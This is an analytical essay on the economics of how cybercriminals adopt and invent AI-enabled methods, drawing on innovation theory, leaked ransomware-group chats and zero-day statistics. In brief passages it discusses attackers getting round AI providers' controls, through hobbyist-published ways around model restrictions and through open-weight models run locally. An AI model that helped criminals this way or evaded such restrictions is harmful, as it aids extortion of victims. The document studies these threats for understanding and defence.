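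The tool maker can also lose its customers. LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the police operation against it, according to Chainalysis figures that Castaño and colleagues cite. A similar fall would reduce the tool maker's gain from 60 to about 12, well below the cost of the workflow.

Cheaper development could also get the workflow built. If AI coding tools cut the affiliate's cost from 60 to 40, the affiliate would gain 2 by building it alone, a thin margin but enough to remove the need for a deal. The tool maker's cost would have to fall from 30 to below 12 before it would build the workflow for a single customer.

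If AI reduces everyone's costs by the same proportion, the affiliate starts building once costs have fallen by more than 30%, while the tool maker waits until they have fallen by more than 60%. Between those points, the affiliate does the work because it keeps more of the gain, even though it is the less capable programmer and spends twice what the tool maker would. Cheaper coding should therefore shift some experimentation from suppliers to the people who run attacks, especially for methods with few other buyers.

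### Fraud among criminals

A supplier with a useful tool still has to convince customers that it works. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio argued that much of the underground economy was a market for lemons. The economist George Akerlof used that phrase for the used-car trade, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Because buyers will pay only for average quality, owners of good cars stay away, the average gets worse and trade may stop.

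Herley and Florêncio, both at Microsoft Research, analyzed public chat channels where criminals traded stolen card numbers and software. Sellers could take the money and vanish, or sell the same card to several people. Some kits for making fraudulent websites secretly sent the stolen passwords to the kit's author. Herley and Florêncio called the resulting cost to buyers a "ripper tax", after the criminals' word for a cheat.

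Herley and Florêncio illustrated the tax with a card number that sells for $3.50 and is worth $35 to a buyer if it is genuine. If buyers insist on doubling their money, that price makes sense only if four in five cards on sale are worthless. For every 1,000 sales, genuine sellers would then receive $700 and cheats $2,800. Nobody has measured the real rate, because the studies they drew on had not observed any completed sales.

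Such distrust would make it much harder to recover the cost of a new AI tool. Suppose an independent programmer spends 30 building the workflow and offers it to affiliates at a flat price. An affiliate who trusts the programmer would pay up to 42, so one sale would cover the cost. An affiliate who thinks four in five such offers are fraudulent would pay at most 8.4, so the programmer would need four sales. Fraud therefore hurts specialised tools most, since they may not have four possible buyers.

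Herley and Florêncio expected successful criminals to avoid losing money to cheats by working repeatedly with the same partners or by forming gangs that did everything themselves. Newcomers would be left to trade with the cheats. If so, an outsider with a good AI tool would struggle to reach the gangs best able to use it.

Criminals have partly solved this problem since then. The chat channels had only crude reputation systems, and cheats could start again under a new nickname. Some later marketplaces let buyers rate sellers. Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery, protects buyers from sellers who send nothing. But a third party can more easily confirm that software has arrived than that it will raise ransoms by 60%.

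Repeated dealing between the same buyers and sellers may matter more than ratings. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 392 people, divided into markets of three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could advertise better goods than they delivered, and buyers rated them after each purchase. When the researchers replaced 20% of the ratings with random ones, the market worked as well as before. When they made 20% of deliveries fail, the market achieved 70% less of the possible gains from trade than the undisturbed one. The researchers suggest that the random ratings did little harm because buyers tended to return to sellers they already knew.

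Failed deliveries also helped the largest seller, whose market share averaged 59%, compared with 41% in the undisturbed markets. A seller with two sales in a round was unlikely to fail both buyers, but a seller with one sale could easily fail its only buyer. Customers might react to an AI tool that fails one time in five much as they would to a missed delivery. If so, unreliable AI would favour established platforms over small vendors, but this evidence comes from volunteers who traded imaginary goods and faced no risk of arrest.

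Profit-sharing gives customers a better guarantee. A tool maker that earns nothing until the victim pays has little reason to sell a useless tool, and the affiliate doesn't need to judge the tool in advance. Drug companies limited their risk in the same way when they dealt with small biotechnology firms. But profit-sharing also weakens the incentive to invent, since a tool maker on 20% gains only 12 from a workflow worth 60.

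### When several stages have to change together

Some innovations change one stage of the work without requiring changes in the others. A negotiator can use a language model to write better English without anyone's permission, and perhaps without the broker's knowledge. Teece calls such innovations autonomous and distinguishes them from systemic innovations, which depend on changes in other parts of a system. Container shipping was closer to systemic, because it required new ships and terminals as well as containers.

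The automated extortion of small victims that *Ransomware 3.0* predicts would probably be systemic too, because brokers would have to supply cheap access in bulk, negotiations would have to run almost unattended, and launderers would have to handle many small payments. A gang that automated only one of these stages would soon face delays at the next.

Suppose that such a redesign also raises profit by 60, but that the broker, the tool maker and the affiliate must each spend 10 to adapt. The tool maker would get 12 of the added profit and the affiliate 42, so both would agree. The broker would get only 6 and so refuses, which stops the project. The affiliate could offer the broker another 5. But once the others have spent their money, a broker they can't replace could demand almost all of the affiliate's 42. Becker and Murphy expect such hold-up to get worse as the number of people with complementary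 tasks grows, so the division of labour should hinder systemic innovations most.

A person who can do several jobs doesn't have to bargain with other specialists over them. Becker and Murphy note that many economists who study the law also get law degrees, which makes it easier to combine the two subjects. Joint training is rarer in health economics because a medical degree costs much more. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision, could make it cheaper for an attacker to cover a second or third specialty.

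The agent wouldn't have to be as good as the specialists. In the original example, the affiliate receives 70 out of 100. If an agent that replaces the broker and the tool maker costs 15, the affiliate is better off alone as long as the operation earns more than 85. Working alone, the affiliate would also keep the whole gain from any later improvement, so it would build the 60-point workflow at any cost below 60. A platform that already offers the workflow is harder to leave, because the affiliate receives 112 there and would have to earn more than 127 alone.

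An agent can't replace every complementary asset. Victims may be more willing to pay a gang with a record of keeping its promises, and somebody still has to launder the money. The attacker may also depend on the AI company. Teece describes oil-processing firms that licensed a technology and then relied on its inventor for the necessary catalyst. The inventor could withhold the catalyst if the firms broke the contract, much as an AI company can close an attacker's account. Attackers can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. *Ransomware 3.0* suggests that a modest open-weight model on one ordinary server would be enough.

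AI could also make specialisation more attractive. In Becker and Murphy's model, general knowledge makes larger teams worthwhile because it helps specialists learn more about their own tasks. If AI mainly improves the work of skilled brokers and programmers, they will have more to sell. But if it gives beginners much of what specialists know, people gain less by specialising in one task (a lower θ), and smaller teams become more profitable. In the extreme case, which some researchers call the "Stand-Alone Complex" scenario, a lone attacker does without the criminal market.

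The available figures don't show which effect is stronger. The rise in hand-offs that Mandiant reported suggests more specialisation. The lone attackers and very small operations in Coveware's cases suggest less, but some of them may have bought access or rented tools. Attackers have already used AI to cover several stages alone, but these cases are too few to show whether the market is becoming less specialised.

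## When the users of tools invent the new uses

Affiliates and fraudsters don't have to wait for a tool maker to build an AI workflow. In many lawful industries, customers who need something that nobody sells make it themselves, and manufacturers start selling it later. *Democratizing Innovation* (2005), by the MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel, gathers eight surveys of product users, including surgeons, librarians and mountain bikers. In each, between 10% and nearly 40% of respondents had developed or modified a product for their own use. The true rates are probably lower, because the surveys mostly went to people who cared a lot about the product, and those who had changed it had more reason to reply.

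*Modeling a Paradigm Shift* (Baldwin and von Hippel, 2011) defines users as people or firms that expect to benefit from using an innovation, and producers as those that expect to benefit from selling it. By this definition, an affiliate is a user of ransomware and a tool maker is a producer. A tool maker that takes a share of each ransom is also partly a user, since it earns more when its customers use the product well.

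### Why the person doing the work often invents first

Most inventive users are what von Hippel calls lead users, people who face a need before most of the market does and expect a large benefit from meeting it. In 1988 he and a colleague surveyed firms that used software to design circuit boards. They identified 38 lead users, whose firms made the densest boards and were unhappy with the software. Of these, 87% had built their own software or modified what they had, compared with 1% of the other 98 respondents.

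A later study of 102 Australian libraries is more useful for thinking about attackers, because it measured incentives and skill separately. About a quarter of the libraries had changed their computerised catalogues far beyond what the manufacturer's settings allowed. These libraries tended to be ahead of the others, with more to gain, better programmers and trouble finding an outside vendor to do the work. Together, the four factors correctly sorted 88% of the libraries into innovators and non-innovators, but guessing that none had innovated would have been right for 74%. The shortage of vendors was the weakest of the four predictors.

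Managers at two catalogue manufacturers said they had usually known about the libraries' needs already and had learned of something new from only 10 to 20% of the modifications. Von Hippel explains that a manufacturer may know about an emerging need for years before it thinks a product would be profitable. The operators of a ransomware platform could likewise know what three of their affiliates want and still wait to build it until thirty want it.

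In other cases the manufacturer doesn't know what the user knows. Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is costly to pass to someone else in a form they can use. His book chapter "Users' Low-Cost Innovation Niches" describes a machine that placed chips on circuit boards. Its developers had tested it on sample boards from the factory, all of them green. Once installed, it failed whenever a board was light yellow. The factory's staff knew that the colours varied but not that this mattered, and the developers didn't think to ask.

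The manager of a fraud centre knows many things like this, such as which excuses victims tend to make shortly before they stop replying. A programmer could learn any one of these facts in a minute, but wouldn't know which of a thousand to ask about. So the manager has an advantage in designing an AI system for the work, even if the programmer is far better at building it.

If users know more about their needs and manufacturers know more about the technology, the two groups should invent different things. Riggs and von Hippel tested this in *Incentives to Innovate and the Sources of Innovation* (1994), which examined 64 innovations in two kinds of scientific instrument for analysing surfaces. Users developed 82% of the 17 innovations that let an instrument do something new, such as imaging tiny magnetic regions. Manufacturers developed 87% of the 24 that made it more convenient or reliable,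 such as computerised adjustment. Users and manufacturers split the improvements in sensitivity, resolution and accuracy about evenly.

Stickiness may not explain this pattern. Scientifically important innovations came mostly from users and commercially important ones from manufacturers, so manufacturers may have chosen the more profitable work. A Japanese study controlled for expected profit in 24 inventory systems that the retailer Seven-Eleven Japan and the equipment maker NEC developed together. It found that the harder it was to transfer the retailer's knowledge of its stores, the more of the related design work the retailer did itself. The study covers only one pair of companies, but it suggests that sticky information matters even after accounting for profit.

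### What AI assistants do to the cost of inventing

Baldwin and von Hippel argue that computers and the internet have moved innovation away from producers. In their model, an innovation is worthwhile for a person or firm if its value (V) exceeds four costs:

V > d + c + u + t

Here d is the cost of design, c the cost of communicating with other people or firms while designing, u the cost of production, and t the cost of transactions, which includes keeping the design secret and making deals. A user who works alone has no communication cost in this model. A producer has to find out what customers want and persuade them to buy, but can spread its costs over all of them.

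Suppose a fraudster spends hours a day sorting replies from potential victims, and an AI workflow that sorted them would be worth 8 to him. Designing it would cost him 20, so he has no reason to build it. A tool maker could design it for 40, spend another 30 on communication and sell it to 20 fraudsters at 5 each, for a profit of 30. In this case, only the tool maker has a reason to invent the workflow.

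If an AI assistant cuts the fraudster's design cost to 4, the fraudster can build the workflow immediately, without waiting for a tool maker to produce the first version. The tool maker can no longer charge much more than 4, because its customers have the same option. But its own design costs have probably fallen too, so it may still profit from customers who would rather not build anything. Baldwin and von Hippel also expect producers to survive alongside inventive users.

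AI coding tools reduce some design costs more than others. Baldwin and von Hippel divide design into deciding what the innovation should do, breaking the problem into parts, solving the parts and putting the solutions together. The tools help most with the last three. Fraudsters still have an advantage in the first because they know the work, and they can also test each version on real conversations the same day. AI therefore makes the programmer's knowledge much easier to obtain, while the fraudster's knowledge remains about as hard to transfer as before. This should favour users, but it is an inference from a model published eleven years before ChatGPT, and no study has measured it among attackers.

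AI changes the other obstacles less. It makes a method easier to translate and document, but for criminals the biggest obstacle to communicating is the risk of being identified. Working alone only partly avoids this risk, because an attacker who uses a commercial assistant reveals the plan to the company that runs it. Production was already cheap, since software costs almost nothing to copy and the model queries in *Ransomware 3.0* cost very little. AI does little to stop criminals from cheating each other, but attackers who build their own tools don't have to buy them from strangers.

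Tool makers could catch up by learning more about their customers' work. DragonForce runs an extortion service that lets it see what a negotiator sees, across many victims. A platform that does this work itself has become a user as well as a producer, by Baldwin and von Hippel's definition.

### Users whom manufacturers would rather not have

Lead users often have friendly relations with manufacturers. In *Harnessing the Hackers*, Flowers (2006) studies users who don't and calls them outlaw users. They ignore or oppose limits set by suppliers, technical standards or the law, and often hide their identities.

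Whether users who modify a product are treated as outlaws depends partly on whether its maker objects. Some makers of PC games tolerated players who modified their products, then gave them tools and eventually hired some of them, while console makers routinely took legal action over similar changes. Sony demanded that a customer remove home-made software for Aibo, its robot dog, from a website, but then withdrew its objections and later released a development kit much like the customer's.

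Flowers's best example is file sharing. Napster, a service for swapping music, had 26.4 million users in February 2001 and shut down that July after a series of lawsuits. It was an easy target because its central servers kept a record of everyone's files. Users quickly adopted Gnutella, which had no central server to shut down. If attackers behave the same way, AI companies that close attackers' accounts will push some of them towards open-weight models and influence what they invent next.

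Flowers says much less about people who break into computers for money. He counts them as outlaw users, but his case study for this group is about companies that borrowed their techniques. Sony BMG, for example, put hidden copy-protection software on millions of music CDs. The case study shows that intruders' methods were useful to others, but it doesn't show who invented them or why.

*Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008) provides better evidence on motives. Its survey covered 2,256 members of two online communities who had disabled the security of Microsoft's Xbox games console. About 20% had contributed code, and the rest only used other people's work. Of the contributors, 96% said they wrote software because it was fun, 88% wanted to improve their programming, and only 45% wanted prestige among other Xbox modifiers.

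Many people nevertheless used the results for piracy. Two-thirds of those who had written nothing said that playing pirated games was an important reason for modifying their consoles, as did 58% of the contributors. People who want to steal can therefore benefit from the work of inventors who mainly enjoyed the puzzle. The same could happen with AI if hobbyists publish ways around a model's restrictions. Attackers with a financial motive could then use the methods of skilled hobbyists without needing a market to buy them in.

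However, console owners are an imperfect guide to how criminals behave. They took little risk in changing machines they owned, and they lost nothing when somebody else copied their code. The survey also covered only visitors to the two websites who chose to answer.

### What to expect of attackers

If attackers resemble the users von Hippel studied, fraudsters and affiliates are likely to find new uses for AI in their daily work. Tool makers are likely to package these uses later, when enough customers want them. Either prediction could prove wrong.

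| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Attackers first apply AI to tasks they already do | Most early cases come from people who are new to the task |
| The first to do so have an unusually pressing need, such as a huge archive of stolen files or victims whose language they can't read | Early users have no greater need than other attackers |
| Tool makers follow with easier and more reliable versions | Tools with new functions go on sale before any attacker has built one |
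| Methods spread because users share them or invent them separately | Methods stay with their inventors until a vendor sells them |

A survey of 291 mountain bikers supports the first prediction. Among those who had built or modified equipment, 84.5% strongly agreed that the idea came from needs they had often experienced themselves. Most also relied on technical knowledge they already had. AI assistants could reduce this reliance by supplying knowledge that the inventor lacks, but the ideas should still come from the inventor's own work.

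The early criminal cases fit this theory only loosely. FulcrumSec, which reportedly used a language model to search a victim's files, was working on a problem every data thief has. The fraud centres Europol describes use voice chatbots for a task their staff used to do, but it isn't clear whether the centres or outside vendors had the idea first. DragonForce's extortion service opened three months before Arete first saw FulcrumSec. If DragonForce used AI from the start, which nobody has shown, that order would be the reverse of what the theory predicts.

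The hypothesis that invention requires incentives and skill to come together predicts that beginners will rarely be first. But a fraudster with ten years' experience who can't program isn't a beginner at fraud. If such users turn out to be early inventors, the hypothesis can still hold, as long as knowledge of the work counts as a skill. Repeated inventions by people who know neither programming nor fraud would be much harder to reconcile with it.

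### When attackers would share a method

Lawful users often give their inventions away, which von Hippel calls free revealing. In *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* (2005), he reports that the Australian libraries shared 56% of their software modifications. Those that kept a modification to themselves said they had no convenient forum for sharing it or thought nobody else would want it. Even competitors sometimes share. In the 19th century, English ironmakers published improvements to their furnaces, and Cornish mine engineers published improvements to their steam engines in a monthly journal.

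Sharing can make sense because secrets rarely last. In a study of 100 American firms, details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year. Several people may also know the same secret, and the one with the least to lose can reveal it to everybody. An inventor who publishes first at least gets the credit, and others may improve the invention.

In a study of four sports communities in Germany, members of the two more competitive ones were less willing to share their inventions, though still quite willing. Competition may not stop attackers from sharing, because they rarely compete for the same victims.

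Defenders are a bigger problem for a fraudster who shares a new method. Suppose the method earns 10 a month and would stay secret for a year, for a total of 120. If the fraudster posts it on a forum and defenders learn to block it after three months, it earns only 30, so the credit for posting it would have to be worth more than 90. But if the method would have leaked and stopped working after four months anyway, keeping it secret would have earned only 40, so posting it costs only 10.

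Attackers are therefore likely to be most willing to share methods that won't last, that many people already know or that defenders can't easily block. Using AI to translate messages, for example, is hard to block. They are likely to keep quiet about methods that are both profitable and easy to stop. Forum posts about prompts and methods therefore probably understate attackers' best work, and a lack of good methods there would be only weak evidence that none exist.

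The risk of arrest also makes credit less valuable. Criminals build their reputations under pseudonyms, so they can't show their work to an employer as an open-source programmer can. A reputation may still bring them customers and partners, but it also leaves a longer trail for investigators.

Attackers can share methods more safely in private than in public. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, found that engineers at competing firms gave each other proprietary know-how when asked, in at least one industry and probably in many. Two ransomware negotiators who trust each other could do the same without alerting defenders. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, point out that users also reveal inventions to manufacturers. An affiliate who gives a workflow to a ransomware platform might get back a version that the platform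 maintains. Both kinds of sharing would spread a method while leaving little for outsiders to find.

AI may make attackers less dependent on each other. Baldwin and von Hippel explain that people in an open project each pay part of the design cost but get the whole design. If five fraudsters split a design cost of 20, each pays 4 for something worth 8 to him. Cooperating is worthwhile only if discussing the design costs each of them less than the 4 he gains, and for criminals the risk of exposure could easily outweigh that gain. If AI reduces the total design cost to 4, each fraudster can pay it alone and no longer needs the others.

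Falling design costs should therefore help lone criminal inventors more than open criminal communities, although Baldwin and von Hippel expect both lone and collaborative invention to grow in the lawful economy. Several attackers may invent the same workflow separately. A method that appears in unconnected groups at about the same time may not have come from a single forum or vendor, so shutting one down might do little to stop it.

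Some people do reveal attack methods widely, partly for status, which may matter more than the Xbox survey suggests. Schulz and Wagner describe an earlier study of four outlaw communities, which found that skilled members let others use their work partly because they enjoyed the attention. An attacker may also publish a tool so that having a copy is no longer evidence of having written it.

Others sell courses, which makes them producers rather than users, because they profit from teaching a method whether or not it works. Suppose a working method earns $2,000 a month and will last six months. Someone who only uses it earns $12,000, while someone who sells a $100 course to 200 people earns $20,000. The most profitable plan may be to use the method for five months and sell the course in the sixth, which earns $30,000 if the buyers don't realise that the method will soon stop working. Someone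 without a working method could also earn $20,000 by selling the same course. A course that promises a new criminal use of AI is therefore poor evidence that the use works, and if it does work, attackers may have been using it for months.

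## What earlier attack methods and leaked group records show about who invents

Older attack methods give better evidence than forum claims because their dates are public and their inventors are mostly known. Leaked messages from criminal groups show who did which job, what it paid and how much effort went into finding new methods.

### From discovery to wide use

| Method | Who developed it | First public | Wide criminal use |
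|---|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | University and industry researchers | 2014 | None at any scale |
| Heartbleed | Security researchers | April 2014 | Within hours |
| EternalBlue | US National Security Agency (NSA) | April 2017, through a leak | Within weeks |
| Log4Shell | A security researcher at Alibaba | December 2021 | Within hours |
| Renting ransomware to affiliates | Criminals | By 2015 | Over several years |
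| Threatening to publish stolen files | Criminals | 2019 | Within about a year |

In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can change the data in neighbouring rows, an effect they called Rowhammer. A year later, Google engineers used it to take control of a computer. But an attacker has to adapt Rowhammer to the victim's hardware and usually needs to be running code on the machine already, and an attacker with that access normally has easier options.

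Heartbleed was a mistake in software that encrypts web traffic. Anyone who sent a server a short malformed request could read pieces of its memory, sometimes including passwords. Within days of the flaw's publication, a 19-year-old student used it to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency. Log4Shell, the Log4j flaw, let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to record a line of text. Collier and Clayton cite both as rare examples of trivial flaws in widely used software.

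The NSA built EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows and reportedly used it in secret for more than five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. Criminals were already using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines when the WannaCry ransomware used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in May. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry. Skilled attackers could have worked out the flaw from Microsoft's fix, but mass attacks began only after the finished tool had been published.

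Criminals came up with the two business methods themselves. Sellers of counterfeit drugs and fake antivirus software had long paid commission to people who brought them customers. By 2015 anyone could use a ransomware kit called Tox in exchange for 20% of the ransoms, which went to its maker. Collier and Clayton write that such services tend to begin when a group that does well with a method partly automates it and then rents it to others, which in von Hippel's terms turns a user into a producer.

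In late 2019, the Maze gang began publishing the files of victims who refused to pay. By then, many companies could restore encrypted files from backups, so gangs needed another threat. About 80 groups have since created such leak sites, according to *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023). Maze couldn't keep the idea secret, because a leak site only works if people can see it. But Maze could still benefit, because the site was cheap to build and could raise ransoms immediately, and rivals who copied it mostly attacked other victims. Weak protection against copying should therefore hold back expensive methods much more than cheap ones.

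### Why some methods spread in hours and others never

Researchers published Rowhammer and Heartbleed in the same year, so publication alone can't explain the difference. Heartbleed took almost no further work to exploit and affected a large share of the web's servers. EternalBlue took a great deal of work, but the NSA had already done it. Rowhammer still required difficult engineering from each attacker and offered little advantage over existing methods.

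A method may also be impractical until something else exists. The cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung described extortion with public-key encryption in 1996, but it became a large criminal business only in 2013, with a program called CryptoLocker. By then criminals could collect ransoms in Bitcoin, and banks couldn't reverse the payments. In Teece's terms, Bitcoin was the complementary asset that extortionists lacked in 1996.

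These histories suggest that a published AI attack will usually spread slowly unless it comes with a usable tool. If a coding model can turn a paper into a working tool in an afternoon, more methods will spread as quickly as Heartbleed did. A coding model would help less with methods that offer attackers nothing they want or that depend on a new way of getting paid.

### Who exploits flaws before there is a fix

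The number of zero-days exploited each year is the closest thing to a regular measure of technical novelty in attacks. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The count combines Google's own investigations with public reports that its researchers consider reliable. Google attributed 42 of the 90 to a type of actor, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

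| Who exploited the flaw | Zero-days in 2025, confirmed or likely |
|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors and their customers | 18 |
| State espionage groups | Up to 15 |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 |
| Unattributed | 48 |

Google firmly attributed 15 zero-days to spyware vendors and 12 to state espionage groups, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. This was the first time vendors had led, but 53% of the total was unattributed, so a few more state cases could reverse the order. The count may also overstate the vendors' activity, because they concentrate on phones and browsers, and an attack on a phone may need three or more flaws, each counted separately.

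The figures show who used a flaw, not who found it. Charrier and colleagues, for example, describe the spyware company Intellexa as both a prolific buyer and a user of zero-days. The figures also include only flaws that somebody detected and disclosed. Yearly changes mean little with numbers this small. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025.

Criminals exploited nine zero-days in 2025, up from five in 2024 but down from ten in 2023. FIN11, the main user of the Cl0p name, or attackers linked to it exploited zero-days in four of the last five years. In 2025, someone claiming to belong to Cl0p stole data through flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before Oracle had a fix. The hypothesis predicts such repeated use of zero-days by a closed group that keeps the whole gain and can use what it learned in one campaign to prepare the next.

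Another case suggests a market for exploits. In July 2025, a group that overlaps with Evil Corp, a Russian criminal organisation, exploited a flaw in the file-compression program WinRAR, the first time Google had seen the group break in with a zero-day. Other attackers were using the same flaw at about the same time, so they may have had a common supplier, but nobody has shown who found the flaw.

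Some state groups plan much further ahead. Charrier and colleagues describe a Chinese-linked campaign that stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code that the attackers could search for new flaws to use against the companies' customers. A ransomware affiliate who needs a payment soon has little reason to steal code that might reveal a useful flaw only a year later.

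### How Conti paid for research

In February 2022, a Ukrainian researcher leaked the internal chats of Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups. Australian criminologists who studied 168,740 of the messages concluded that the group was structured like an ordinary hierarchical company, according to The Nightly's *Conti leaks*. KELA's *Analysis of leaked Conti's internal data* (2022) found that the attackers at first discussed Ryuk, Conti and Maze as separate projects, and only later formed a single gang.

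In one message, a manager called Mango listed the monthly payroll of the teams under him, which gives an unusually direct view of what the group spent on research. Gray and colleagues reproduce the list.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Gathering public information | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
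| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

The research team accounted for 8.5% of this payroll, or $150,000 a year. Chainalysis put Conti's total proceeds for 2021 at $180 million, though affiliates took most of that. If the core group kept 20%, the most common share in the payments that Gray and colleagues traced, it received about $36 million, and the research team cost about 0.4% of that. Adding the reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works, brings the figure to 1.2%. Mango's list omits other parts of Conti and what the researchers studied, so the true share could be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for Conti to resemble a research organisation.

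Much of Conti's technical work went into keeping old methods effective. A senior employee told a new tester that Microsoft updated its Windows antivirus software about every four hours, so staff had to recheck Conti's malware each time. He called the work "not difficult, but monotonous", according to Krebs on Security (2022), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs. The gang also fit RUSI's comparison with a badly run start-up, as it repeatedly lost control of infected computers through simple oversights such as unpaid bills for internet domains.

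Most employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, although Mango said some programmers made $5,000 to $10,000. Many coders apparently had no share in the ransoms, according to a security researcher quoted in *The Workaday Life of the World’s Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang*. CyberTalk's *Conti ransomware gang has employee of the month program* (2022) reports that negotiators received a commission of only 0.5 to 1%. Karakurt's negotiator received at least ten times that rate.

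Conti and its leaders were closer to an integrated actor than most ransomware groups, but its employees had little more reason to invent than LockBit's salaried developer. Some didn't know that their employer was a criminal gang, so they could hardly have suggested a better way to extort its victims. In a group like this, new methods depend on whether the leaders think of them or hire people to look for them.

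### Black Basta and The Gentlemen

In February 2025, someone leaked more than 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a ransomware group whose leader had been a senior figure in Conti. The messages cover September 2023 to September 2024, when ChatGPT was already widely available. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* shows that the group put serious effort into its own tools. It spent a year developing Pikabot, a program for installing other malware, after police shut down the one it had relied on. One programmer had worked for two years on software for controlling hacked computers, although attackers could already use existing products for this. Most of this work replaced tools that the group could no longer use or wanted to make harder to detect.

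Black Basta also rented tools, including one that cost about $4,000 a month. The developer of another, DarkGate, had 28 subscribers and asked for $1 million for a year of exclusive use. The gang decided to rent it for several months instead. It was apparently unwilling to pay that much to keep a tool from its competitors, as one would expect if gangs rarely compete for the same victims.

The group's members used ChatGPT for work they already did, such as writing formal letters in English, debugging code and translating malware from one programming language to another. When one member accidentally alerted an employee at a victim company, he used ChatGPT to write a message that passed off the intrusion as a routine network check. The leader ordered some of these uses and bought accounts for the team. But the negotiator, Tinker, told him that the search for victims' contact details was being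 automated through OpenAI's programming interface. If Tinker set this up himself, he is a good example of a user who improves his own work without waiting for a programmer.

The clearest record of a gap between incentive and skill comes from The Gentlemen, a ransomware platform that appeared in 2025. It named about 330 victims in the first five months of 2026, more than any group except Qilin. Part of its internal chats leaked that May. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) identifies nine active accounts. The administrator, zeta88, writes the ransomware, runs the servers, hands out targets and takes part in attacks himself. Affiliates keep 90% of each ransom and often split that share among several people.

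Zeta88 said he had built the group's control panel in three days with AI, but warned that the user still has to understand and correct the code. Members also discussed having an AI model sort through stolen files. Protagor, who helped with intrusions, suggested renting computing power and running an open-weight model on hundreds of gigabytes of victims' data, according to KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026). He admitted, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." Check Point found no sign that the group had carried out the plan.

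One of the group's negotiations shows who would have gained from a tool that found better evidence in stolen files. The attackers demanded $250,000 and settled for $190,000. If better evidence had secured the other $60,000, the affiliates would have gained $54,000 and the administrator, zeta88, $6,000. The group left that tool as an idea but built the control panel, which zeta88 programmed. The panel saved him work, and he kept that whole benefit. He may simply have found it easier to build, and he earns more than 10% when he joins an attack.

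AI may also have helped zeta88 become that programmer. Krebs on Security (2026) describes posts at a hacker training course, apparently by the same person, that show him struggling with standard tools. The security company PRODAFT found that he now uses AI to develop and maintain the ransomware. Practice could explain some of the improvement. PRODAFT and Check Point believe zeta88 wrote the posts, but KELA attributes them to a separate member of the group.

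By October 2026, affiliates were using AI as well as discussing it. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes an "AI-driven intrusion ecosystem" run by affiliates of two platforms. The company found seven of their servers open to the internet, with 8,257 AI messages and 46 builds of encryption software (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*). Heavy use makes sense among affiliates, since they keep 90% of the ransom. The number of messages can't show whether they found new uses or copied familiar ones.

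One affiliate of the ransomware group The Gentlemen ran his own leak site to avoid a fee of only 10% while extorting about two dozen victims, according to *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026). Operators who expect such cheating have less reason to build expensive features for their affiliates.

Vectra AI's *From Conti to The Gentlemen* argues that ransomware groups have become smaller and less centralised, from roughly 100 people on Conti's payroll to the loose circle around zeta88. This is what one would expect if AI lets each person do more. But the comparison is rough, because The Gentlemen has affiliates who don't appear in the leaked chats. Police pressure may also have done more than AI to move groups away from large payrolls.

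Leaks also spread methods between gangs. KELA found members of The Gentlemen studying screenshots of chats from Black Basta, a competitor, to learn how it chose targets, wrote convincing emails and reused stolen passwords. Someone had leaked the chats about a year earlier to harm Black Basta.

### Workers who can't see the whole job

Many people in cybercrime do much narrower work than writing ransomware. Qiaoyu Luo and Yun Zhao studied such work in China, using interviews from 2020 to 2022 with former cybercriminals, security professionals and police. Groups there split fraud, identity theft and money laundering into simple, repetitive tasks, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how industrialised cybercrime recruits law-abiding citizens*. Each task needs little skill and may look legal by itself, so groups can recruit strangers through social media and ordinary job sites,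 whereas earlier gangs relied on friends and relatives.

Luo and Zhao were interested in recruitment, and their interviews can't show how common this is. Still, the arrangement is a problem for the idea that users invent. Someone who copies names into forms all day knows that task very well, but a worker who doesn't know what the forms are for can't judge which change would make the fraud more profitable, and secrecy discourages questions. The sticky information that gives users their advantage is therefore split up, and only the organiser can put it together.

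The organiser has a strong reason to explore AI, since simple repetitive tasks are usually the easiest to automate and every worker replaced is one fewer who might talk to the police. Cheap labour weakens that reason. In fraud of this kind, the first AI uses should come from managers who are short of staff rather than from workers on the line, who mostly follow instructions.

### States that hire and states that buy

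A state can employ its own attackers, as the NSA does, or pay companies to attack for it. An agency with its own staff doesn't have to bargain over a new method or reveal it to a buyer, and it can fund years of research that may produce nothing. Its staff still specialize. Collier and Clayton note that vulnerability researchers, even those in state groups, rarely use their discoveries in attacks themselves. But because researchers and intruders work for the same agency, it can pay one team to solve the other's problem.

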